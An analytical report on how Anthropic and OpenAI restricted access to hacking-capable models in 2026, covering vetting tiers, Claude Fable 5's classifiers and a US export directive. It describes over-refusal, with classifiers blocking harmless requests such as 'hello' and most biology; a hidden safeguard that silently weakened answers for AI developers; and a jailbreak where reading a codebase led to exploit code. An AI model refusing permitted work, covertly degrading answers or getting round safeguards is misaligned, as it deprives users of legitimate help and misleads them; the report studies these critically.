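In April, OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It proposed instead to use automated checks to give access to anyone who could show they were trustworthy. Sam Altman, its chief executive, also criticised Anthropic's approach that spring. Then, on 7 May, OpenAI announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that its own new hacking model would be available only as a limited preview.

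This looks inconsistent, and by November it looked more so. OpenAI could fairly answer that it never promised the same access to every model, and that a model it rates Critical needs more care than one it rates High. Anthropic had made a similar argument about Mythos Preview. Once each company had a model it considered dangerous enough, it first gave access only to a small group it had chosen.

Software can compare a face with a passport, but a person still has to set the rules on what counts as a good reason for access. OpenAI's factors include an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This requires a judgement about usefulness, which probably favours a large security company over a two-person firm with the same skills and an equally clean record.

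Anthropic moved the other way. It had said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had about 200 participants, so even if the true number were 200,000, the programme reached one in a thousand. On 6 October Anthropic opened Mythos to applications through its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had covered only its less restricted models, and moved the Glasswing members into the top tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three:

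| Tier | Kind of work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but running late because of demand |
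| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids and payments between banks | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

The two programmes now look much alike, but individuals can still get Mythos from Anthropic for defensive work, while OpenAI gives only organisations access to the hacking capabilities of its best models.

Both companies also make money from the customers they approve. Axios observed that selective access lets them sell the models while keeping dangerous skills away from attackers, at a time when both were considering listing their shares. It called them "kingmakers", because a security company with access might find flaws and build products that its competitors could not match. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* adds that the restricted launch had elements of a publicity stunt, like OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019. The comparison is only partly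 fair, because OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse of GPT-2, whereas other organisations confirmed that the flaws Mythos Preview found were real.

That evidence justifies some restriction, but it doesn't show that the companies themselves should choose the users. Both companies publish what applicants must provide, but under their rules, rejected applicants can't appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic lets applicants try again after seven days. It can also withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies.

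The companies' wider safety policies don't limit that discretion much either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The policies often used phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions, and most had little independent oversight. The study covers risk management in general and predates these access programmes, but a company that reserves its biggest safety decisions for itself will probably do the same with applications for access.

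Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually run projects like Glasswing. Such a body could publish its acceptance rates and hear appeals, but it would still need the companies' help to judge what each model can do. So far the main outside participant is the US government, which helps Anthropic review every application for the top tier.

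### Small firms and foreign researchers

Anthropic asks testing companies applying for Red Team Access to provide one recognised form of proof, such as an industry accreditation or public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without one can apply if it has a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent redacted report or client reference. This is a fair attempt to let small firms in, but it excludes talented testers who work alone or whose company is less than a year old.

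The security rules also cost a small firm more in proportion to its size. Red Team Access requires background checks, devices that the organisation controls, and limits on outgoing network traffic. A bank already has these, but three consultants with their own laptops would have to buy and manage them. The firm can't fully avoid these costs by relying on a larger one, since Anthropic requires separate approval before anyone uses the models for clients.

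Small organisations can benefit indirectly. OpenAI lets companies including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco build its models into security products and services, so a small business can buy protection without being approved itself. But businesses that might have competed with those companies become their customers instead. A repair to Linux or Firefox, by contrast, helps everyone who installs it, whoever found the flaw.

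All of the outside companies named at Glasswing's launch were American. The June expansion made the programme more international, and by the end of that month OpenAI had partners in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea, as well as the EU. Foreign users nevertheless remained more exposed than American ones to decisions they could not influence. When OpenAI announced those partnerships, US export controls were preventing Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its newest models. A European power company that wants Anthropic's highest tier now has to accept US government involvement in the review, which it may dislike if it has to describe weaknesses in its own grid.

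### Stolen and borrowed accounts

Identity checks show who opened an account, but not what that person intends or who will be using the account a month later. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, which makes it harder to use somebody else's passport. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number.

A vetted account is an attractive target because the provider has already removed most of its guardrails. It may also contain a list of unpatched flaws, which could be worth more to a thief than the model. Fraudsters had already abused Anthropic's security researcher accounts to copy Claude.

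Anthropic has therefore added rules on how approved users connect. Much of the risk comes from API keys, the secret codes that let a customer's software use the model. Anyone who copies a key can use it. For Defense Access, keys must expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Anthropic will not allow them at all. It already requires the two higher tiers to switch off keys on its own developer platform. Banning keys makes sense because an attacker can do serious damage in less than seven days. The criminals who used one stolen token to take over a victim's cloud systems needed only hours.

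Hardware keys and approved network addresses make an account harder to steal remotely. They protect much less against an employee who abuses their own access or lets a friend use it, as the contractor in the Mythos case apparently did. The limits of 75 and 25 users reduce the number of people who could do this and make unusual behaviour easier to notice.

Monitoring is the remaining defence, so vetted users give up some privacy. Anthropic keeps requests to Mythos for 30 days by default, although some customers with existing zero-retention contracts can keep those terms. It is also developing a system that would run automated checks on records stored in the customer's own cloud. Without such an arrangement, a security firm has to leave details of its clients' weaknesses on an AI company's servers.

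Vetting users also doesn't stop the model from making mistakes. OpenAI warns that a model with fewer safeguards is riskier even when its user is honest, because it may do things the user didn't authorise. The company recommends running such models in isolated environments, and offers a mode in which software reviews risky actions before the agent takes them. Goller told Infosecurity Magazine that customers have to limit what an agent can reach inside their own networks, because a guardrail in the model can't do this for them.

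### The cost of vetting at scale

Neither company has published what its checks cost, but a rough example shows why both rely on automation. Suppose 200,000 organisations and individuals apply. Automated identity checks at $2 each would cost $400,000. Having a specialist who earns $60 an hour spend five hours on each application would add $60 million and take about 560 people a full year. If specialists reviewed only the riskiest tenth of applications, their work would cost $6 million and take about 56 people.

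Applications that need specialist reviewers are the hardest to speed up. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days, but its Red Team Access reviews were taking more than two weeks at the start of December. Red Team Access reviewers have to judge whether a test report is genuine and whether the applicant had permission to do the work. Somebody also has to recheck approved organisations when staff leave or ownership changes.

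More applicants also mean more mistakes. If 1% of the 200,000 applicants were criminals and the checks caught 95% of them, 100 would still get in. If the provider admits only 200 organisations it already knows, the expected number is close to zero, but nearly all legitimate defenders are left without access. Tiers are a reasonable compromise, because a provider can accept some mistakes at the lowest level and spend its reviewers' time on the few applicants who want a model that refuses almost nothing.

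## Claude Fable 5: a public model behind strict guardrails

On 9 June 2026, two months after limiting Mythos Preview to selected organisations, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale. The model has two versions with the same weights. The public version, Claude Fable 5, runs behind strict safety classifiers, some of which are switched off in Claude Mythos 5, the version for vetted users. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, described the public settings as "deliberately more conservative". She expected wrongly redirected requests to become rarer as testing continued.

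Mythos 5 keeps some guardrails too. Anthropic lifted the hacking safeguards for members of Project Glasswing. It planned to give a small group of biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the hacking ones still on, so anyone who stole a biologist's account would get little help with hacking. Both forms cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, 60% less than Mythos Preview but twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models.

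### From a request to a fallback

For every request to Fable, classifiers check everything the model would read, not just the latest message. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, this includes files, web search results and whatever Claude has stored in its memory about the user. Text the user never typed can therefore set off a classifier. The checks continue while Fable is writing, so they can also stop an answer partway through.

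The classifiers cover four subjects:

| Subject | What sets off a fallback | Model that answers instead |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Building exploits, malware or attack tools, and some routine security work | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology and chemistry | Most requests at launch; since August, mainly professional research with possible harmful uses | Opus 4.8 at launch, later Opus 5 |
| Distillation | Signs that someone is collecting answers to train another model | An Opus model |
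| Frontier AI development | A few tasks, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train a model across many machines | An Opus model |

When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the system runs the same request on an Opus model, shows the user a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back. The flagged request remains in the conversation and can set off the classifier again, so Anthropic suggests editing it before switching back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, API customers get a refusal with a stated reason unless they have set up a fallback themselves.

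Falling back to Opus 4.8 limits misuse only to the extent that Opus is less capable than Fable. With its classifiers on, Fable performed about as well at hacking as Opus 4.8, so a criminal who triggers the classifiers can still use Opus 4.8, subject to that model's own safeguards.

Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, namely those that the biology, distillation and AI development classifiers stop before Fable has written anything. It does this to make bulk attacks on the safeguards expensive. Anthropic says that false positives are rarest in these categories, but a biologist whose harmless 100,000-token request was blocked would pay $1 for the block and then pay again for the Opus answer, less a credit for reprocessing the text.

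Before the launch, an outside bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Another outside tester found that Fable complied with none of the tester's one-off harmful requests about hacking, even with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first trial. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every jailbreak, and aims to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

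### A boundary drawn wide on purpose

Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block some requests that it considers probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this the safety margin and describes it as much larger than in any earlier launch by the company.

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 (harmless) to 100 (dangerous), and every dangerous request should score at least 70. If the classifier can score a request up to 20 points too low, a cut-off at 70 will miss some dangerous requests, while a cut-off at 50 will catch them all. The lower cut-off also blocks harmless requests that score between 50 and 70, and these requests make up the safety margin. The margin also protects against weak jailbreaks. A trick that lowers scores by 15 points would get a request scoring 60 past the cut-off at 50, but not one scoring 90.

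For hacking, Anthropic has published a detailed account of where it wants the boundary to be:

| Class of request | Examples | What Fable's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block, until Anthropic can better control who gets access |
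| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, teaching | Allow |

"Dual-use" work is work that both attackers and defenders do. A classifier can't verify from a conversation that a penetration tester has the client's permission, so Anthropic blocks all high-risk dual-use work in Fable and reserves it for vetted users.

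The line between the two dual-use classes will keep moving. Anthropic wants Fable to find a software flaw if other widely available models could find it too. This applies the idea of marginal risk to individual requests. As those models improve, Fable should be allowed to find more. The rule is hard to apply because a classifier often has to decide before anyone knows which flaws a search will turn up.

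### Why Anthropic blocked nearly all biology

Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. By June, Anthropic was no longer sure that this was enough. It judged that the model without guardrails could not yet replace the few world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a new kind of biological weapon, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced team.

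In one test, the model predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell. Gene therapies use such viruses to carry genes into cells. The model outperformed software made for protein problems, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. Shell assembly is the virus's easiest trait to predict, but somebody designing a dangerous virus would need the same skill.

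Other evidence was more mixed. Anthropic compared seven chemists who used the model to plan a new chemical weapon with three who had only the internet. It concluded that the model gave significant help, but ten people are too few to measure how much. The model also made arithmetic mistakes and presented invented quantities as confidently as sourced ones.

A classifier also has trouble telling good intentions from bad ones in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples: live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood pressure drug captopril, whose developers isolated toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable by weeks or months. It released the model at once and blocked almost all biology, which gave programmers earlier access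 but mostly disadvantaged biologists.

The classifiers offer no protection if somebody steals the weights. Anthropic concedes in the system card that a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of reaching the unguarded biology capabilities, for example by theft, though the company did not believe any state was prioritizing this. Well-resourced attackers, one of Anthropic's main reasons for blocking so much biology, are also the most able to bypass the classifiers entirely.

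### "Hello" and other false positives

Complaints began within a day, and Claburn (2026) collected several in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, said Claude Code switched him to Opus at the start of nearly every session, including one where he had typed only "hello!". The immunologist Derya Unutmaz said the word "cancer" was enough to trigger the guardrails. Another user could not get Fable to edit the résumé of a software security architect. The developer Addy Osmani lost access to Fable while working on a statistics calculator for clinical trial data.

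Famulare's case is strange because he had no files open that could have triggered a classifier. The checks also cover memory and connected services, so the trigger may have been something he had not typed that day. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

False positives also made the model difficult to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent testing organisations could not test Fable fully because it refused some of their questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the programming test ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so a score would have reflected Opus at least as much as Fable. Some testers also withheld their private questions because Anthropic had begun to keep all requests to models of this class for 30 days.

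In June, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, which led to US export controls and a suspension of almost three weeks. Before the relaunch on 1 July, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but acknowledged that it would also flag more harmless coding and debugging. it-daily's *False Positives* describes developers who asked Fable to look for unused lines of code and got a response from Opus instead. Common programming terms in a project's files, such as "unsafe" and "hook", could also cause a block or a fallback.

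### How many requests Anthropic redirected

Press reports disagree about how common fallbacks were. Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem* gives a rate of about 0.05% of queries and attributes the number to Anthropic. Anthropic's own launch announcement instead reports that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions.

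The 0.05% figure does not appear in the launch announcement or in Anthropic's later posts on Fable's safeguards. It may come from the company's earlier research on weapons classifiers, in which the final system would have refused 0.05% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The figure of under 5% of sessions is therefore more reliable.

A session can contain many requests, so the share of requests that fell back was probably much lower than 5%. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of a fallback, a 5% rate for sessions would mean about 0.26% of requests. With 100 requests per session, which is plausible for a long coding task, it would mean about 0.05% of requests. The press figure could therefore be roughly right by accident, but converting one rate into the other requires knowing how many requests sessions contain.

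The 5% includes every request that Anthropic meant to redirect, so it is not a false positive rate either. It is also an average over very different users. At launch, a novelist might never have seen a fallback, while a biologist would have seen one almost every time they asked about their work.

### The hidden safeguard against building rival models

When Fable's safeguard on frontier AI development detected such work, it originally made the model's answers less useful without telling the user, rather than switching to Opus. The methods included changing the user's request, adjusting the model's internal states as it wrote, and retraining a small part of the model. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted the system card's passage on this before Anthropic rewrote it. Distillation was one of the categories with a visible fallback, although the Stimson Center described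 it as the hidden one.

Anthropic expected the hidden safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could have been large. If they sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened the answers to roughly 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). AI developers probably send more than average, which would lower the share.

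Anthropic restricted this work because it worried about helping other companies build equally powerful models with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, so the restriction also served its business.

In a statement on X, reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic gave a practical reason for hiding the safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard, for example by rewording a request until the notice disappears, so it has to withstand a lot of testing and takes time to build. Attackers can't easily tell when they have got past a hidden safeguard, so Anthropic could make it narrower and release it quickly, with very few false positives.

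*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several critics with quite different views on AI policy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it greatly strengthened the claim that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried, so the frontier would keep advancing and Anthropic would become more powerful relative to everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, feared that the safeguard would hinder scientists who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

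*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* also argues that researchers could reasonably expect this safeguard to catch more than Anthropic intended, because the company's safeguards had often done so before. It adds that Anthropic could have used here the visible fallback it already had for its other three categories.

Hiding the safeguard reduced the number of false positives but made each one worse for the user. A user who sees a fallback notice can rephrase the request, complain or try another company's model, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may build on it, which could cause a research team to lose weeks. Outsiders could not have checked Anthropic's claim of "very few false positives", because affected users would not have known they had anything to report.

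Anthropic reversed the policy within two days of the launch. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and that API customers would get a reason for each refusal. It also warned that the visible safeguard would be easier to work around, so keeping it robust would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved. AI researchers would therefore face more errors than before but could now detect them, which is better for anyone who has to rely on the answers. Willison welcomed the change but thought that Anthropic should drop the category. The help page still listed the category in September.

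### Grading jailbreaks by severity

The Amazon researchers' discovery raised the question of how serious a jailbreak has to be before a developer or a government should act, which the industry had no agreed way to answer. Anthropic drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published it after the relaunch. The scale runs from CJS-0, for merely informative findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

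An assessor scores the jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools that are already available?
- On how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- How little effort and skill with AI models does someone need to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker get hold of the technique?

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. If the first score is zero, the assessment stops at CJS-0, however easy the jailbreak is to find and use. The assessor can raise the provisional level, for instance if the developer cannot quickly repair the fault, but cannot lower it. This prevents a company from arguing down an embarrassing result, but the company can still be lenient when it gives the original scores, so the scale would be more convincing with an independent assessor.

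Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a serious rating. The same jailbreak would now rate CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

This makes sense for deciding what to repair first. But the baseline rises over time, as it does for marginal risk, so a jailbreak that is rated high today could be rated low in a year, even if attackers can by then do far more damage with any leading model.

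For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are using to disable a power grid, Anthropic promised to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity. It also began setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock and invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. The severity scale covers only hacking, so a jailbreak for biological weapons would need a different scale.

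### Narrower classifiers from August

On 7 August Anthropic announced that fallbacks on biology requests had dropped by about 85%. It had rewritten the rules for what the biology classifier allows, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on them, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable could now explain lab results and symptoms, teach biology, and help doctors and nurses with more of their work. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic advised against using it for professional biology research or drug development.

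The 85% comes from Anthropic's own testing across its products, and it measures all fallbacks rather than false positives. Suppose the old classifier redirected 1,000 biology requests, including 100 that Anthropic really wanted to stop. With the new one, 150 fallbacks remain:

| | Old classifier | New classifier, none missed | New classifier, 40 missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fallbacks | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |
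| Requests Anthropic wanted to stop | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| False positives | 900 | 50 | 90 |

Fallbacks would drop by 85% in both cases, and harmless users would hardly notice the difference, but the second would be much more dangerous. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but did not say in its announcement how often the classifier missed harmful requests. The company had published the success rate of attacks on its 2025 classifiers, so it could presumably have measured something similar here.

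Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, together with Mythos 5.1, its less restricted form. According to MacRumors (2026), Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer false positives on hacking. The rate may still have been no lower than at Fable's original launch, because the classifier Anthropic added before the July relaunch had increased false positives by an unknown amount. If it had multiplied them by 2.5, a 60% cut would only have returned the rate to its original level. The help page, which covers both versions, still warned users to expect high fallback rates on routine security tasks.

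Anthropic also started a Life Sciences Verification Program, which let approved scientists use Mythos 5.1 for biology. It planned to open enrolment to more scientists soon afterwards. But it limited Mythos 5.1 to companies and individuals in the United States, so at first a virologist in France could use neither form of the model for virology.

Alongside Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced its system for keeping records in the customer's own cloud. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reported that the system would arrive later in the year. The system might also reassure the testers who had withheld their questions.

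Anthropic released further versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, but by the end of that month it had paused general releases of new frontier models because of its misuse classifiers. In June it had released the model despite imprecise classifiers, blocking more requests to compensate, but it chose to wait before releasing more capable ones.

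## Governments take control of access: the United States in June 2026

Until June 2026, American AI companies largely decided for themselves who could use their models. The federal government then intervened in two launches within a month. It ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and it asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a small group of customers.

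| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary review of new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers |
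| 30 June | Commerce ends the controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to the public |

### A voluntary review

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not like "certain aspects". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, cites reports that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders had called him beforehand.

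The final order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals only with hacking. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to help decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. Officials had 60 days to design the scheme.

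Under the order's text, the 30-day review comes before even a limited preview, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. News reports, however, generally described the 30 days as a review before public release.

The order also states that its section on new models does not authorise mandatory licences or permits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought this too weak. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that on 10 June he called for mandatory tests covering hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Two days later, the government blocked Anthropic's models by other means.

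### Why a rule about foreigners cut off everyone

Anthropic received the directive from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* cites a Fortune report, based on a source familiar with Anthropic, that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

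Anthropic could not comply just by blocking foreign countries, because the directive also covered foreign nationals in the United States, such as a French engineer working in Chicago. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

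More time would have solved only part of the problem. Anthropic could have asked for identity documents, but a US driving licence does not show whether its holder is a citizen, and the company said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable. Business accounts would have been difficult too. If one worker in ten is a foreign national, a firm with 50 randomly chosen employees has about a 0.5% chance of employing none (0.9<sup>50</sup>), so nearly every customer of that size would have had to sort its staff by nationality.

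### The evidence of a jailbreak

Commerce did not publish the letter. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, somebody had got past Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

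The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Accounts differed on how serious the findings were. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites public reports that the method unlocked unrestricted hacking skills, including finding unknown flaws and writing working exploits. Anthropic said the demonstration it first reviewed had found a few minor flaws that were already known. It later acknowledged that Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw described in the Amazon report.

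Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws that Fable had found. At least eight models could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

If those results are right, the bypass added almost no risk. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable. A skilled attacker might have obtained more with the same method. A government that had just learned of the bypass had reason to find out whether that was so, but it could have done so without treating the first report as proof of a serious jailbreak.

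### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching particular Chinese customers. The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it covered every foreign national in the world.

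Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also let the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

The firm thinks the models' reported hacking skills give the second ground some factual support, but it describes the wider use of these powers as new in several ways:

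- **The model as technology.** Earlier rules had covered weights or source code. If the letter controls the model itself, Commerce has never done this before.
- **Remote use as an export.** Anthropic's customers never received the weights. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software, without a transfer of technology or source code, was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that existing law does not.
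- **Worldwide reach.** The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter applied equally to a Canadian accountant.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce ended the controls 18 days after imposing them, which may leave a court with little to decide. Commerce's legal theory could therefore remain in place without being tested in court, and Mayer Brown warns that it could extend to any company selling AI services from the cloud.

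The directive did not strictly contradict the executive order, because the order's disclaimer limits only what one section authorises and Commerce relied on older export law. Still, a company that read on 2 June that the new process would require no licence could hardly have expected to need one on 12 June.

### OpenAI's 20 customers

OpenAI agreed to a government request and so avoided an order. It showed the government GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models before their launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Lutnick on 24 June. Two days later the company began a limited preview. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes this as a step taken at the government's request.

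OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the participants' names with the government, but an Associated Press report published by AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), said that the administration had approved the roughly 20 customers. OpenAI could still choose its own customers if it only had to share their names, but not if it needed the government's approval. Quartz (2026) reported that the administration also approved the general release on 9 July, so OpenAI probably needed permission in practice.

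No reported jailbreak had prompted the request. OpenAI rated Sol below its own Critical level for hacking and said the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at completing attacks. It also admitted that its tests could not cover every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools. These gaps were a reason to start with limited access, but OpenAI objected to making government approval the "long-term default" because that would keep the best tools from defenders and foreign partners, among others.

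OpenAI agreed to the administration's request because it thought this was the quickest way to a wider release. The company was legally free to refuse, but its main competitor had lost two products because of the same administration two weeks earlier, which must have put some pressure on OpenAI to agree.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Also on 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. For several days, some organisations could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer guardrails, while the more heavily guarded Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone. This was a strange result for a rule meant to reduce the danger from missing guardrails, though the government may have trusted the organisations using Mythos more than it trusted the classifiers protecting Fable.

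The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic trained a classifier to block Amazon's method. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the department's testing centre, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

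Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce". Some of Anthropic's promises continued work it had done with the government for almost two years. But Anthropic made the promises while its newest public model was unavailable, so they are weak evidence of what companies would offer under a truly voluntary scheme.

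### Security and evidence

Sacks, who now helps lead Trump's council of technology advisers, blamed Amodei for officials' alarm. He said on a podcast that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks thought this was partly true because the model had advanced hacking skills.

Anthropic's own conduct supports the administration's case. The company had refused to make Mythos Preview generally available because it considered the model dangerous, and Fable has the same weights as Mythos 5. If such a model is safe to sell only because of its classifiers, a report of a way to bypass them deserves a fast response. Officials may also have had information they could not publish.

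This is a reasonable argument for investigating quickly, and perhaps for a brief suspension. But it doesn't explain the nationality rule, since an American criminal could have used the same bypass. That rule probably has more to do with the law Commerce chose, which is meant to keep technology from foreigners, than with the danger itself.

Anthropic mainly objected that withdrawing models over a single narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer. The UK AI Security Institute's findings support this, because by late 2025 its testers had found a universal jailbreak, a much more serious fault, in every system they had tried. A workable rule would have to depend on how much harm a jailbreak makes possible.

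Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the directive. SC Media counted 126 signatures, at least 26 of them from current or former heads of security. The signatories argued that the bypass only let people review code for flaws, which defenders do every day, and that other models could do the same. Stamos, who had read an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" thought the action had a factual basis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

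That was an exaggeration. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who also opposed the directive, accused some signatories of playing down hacking skills they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, found the letter contradictory and pointed out that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway. Many signatories, including Stamos, work for companies that sell security products and would benefit from better models. But the signatories' point about the evidence doesn't depend on how dangerous Mythos is, because nobody has publicly shown that the bypass gave access to its most dangerous abilities.

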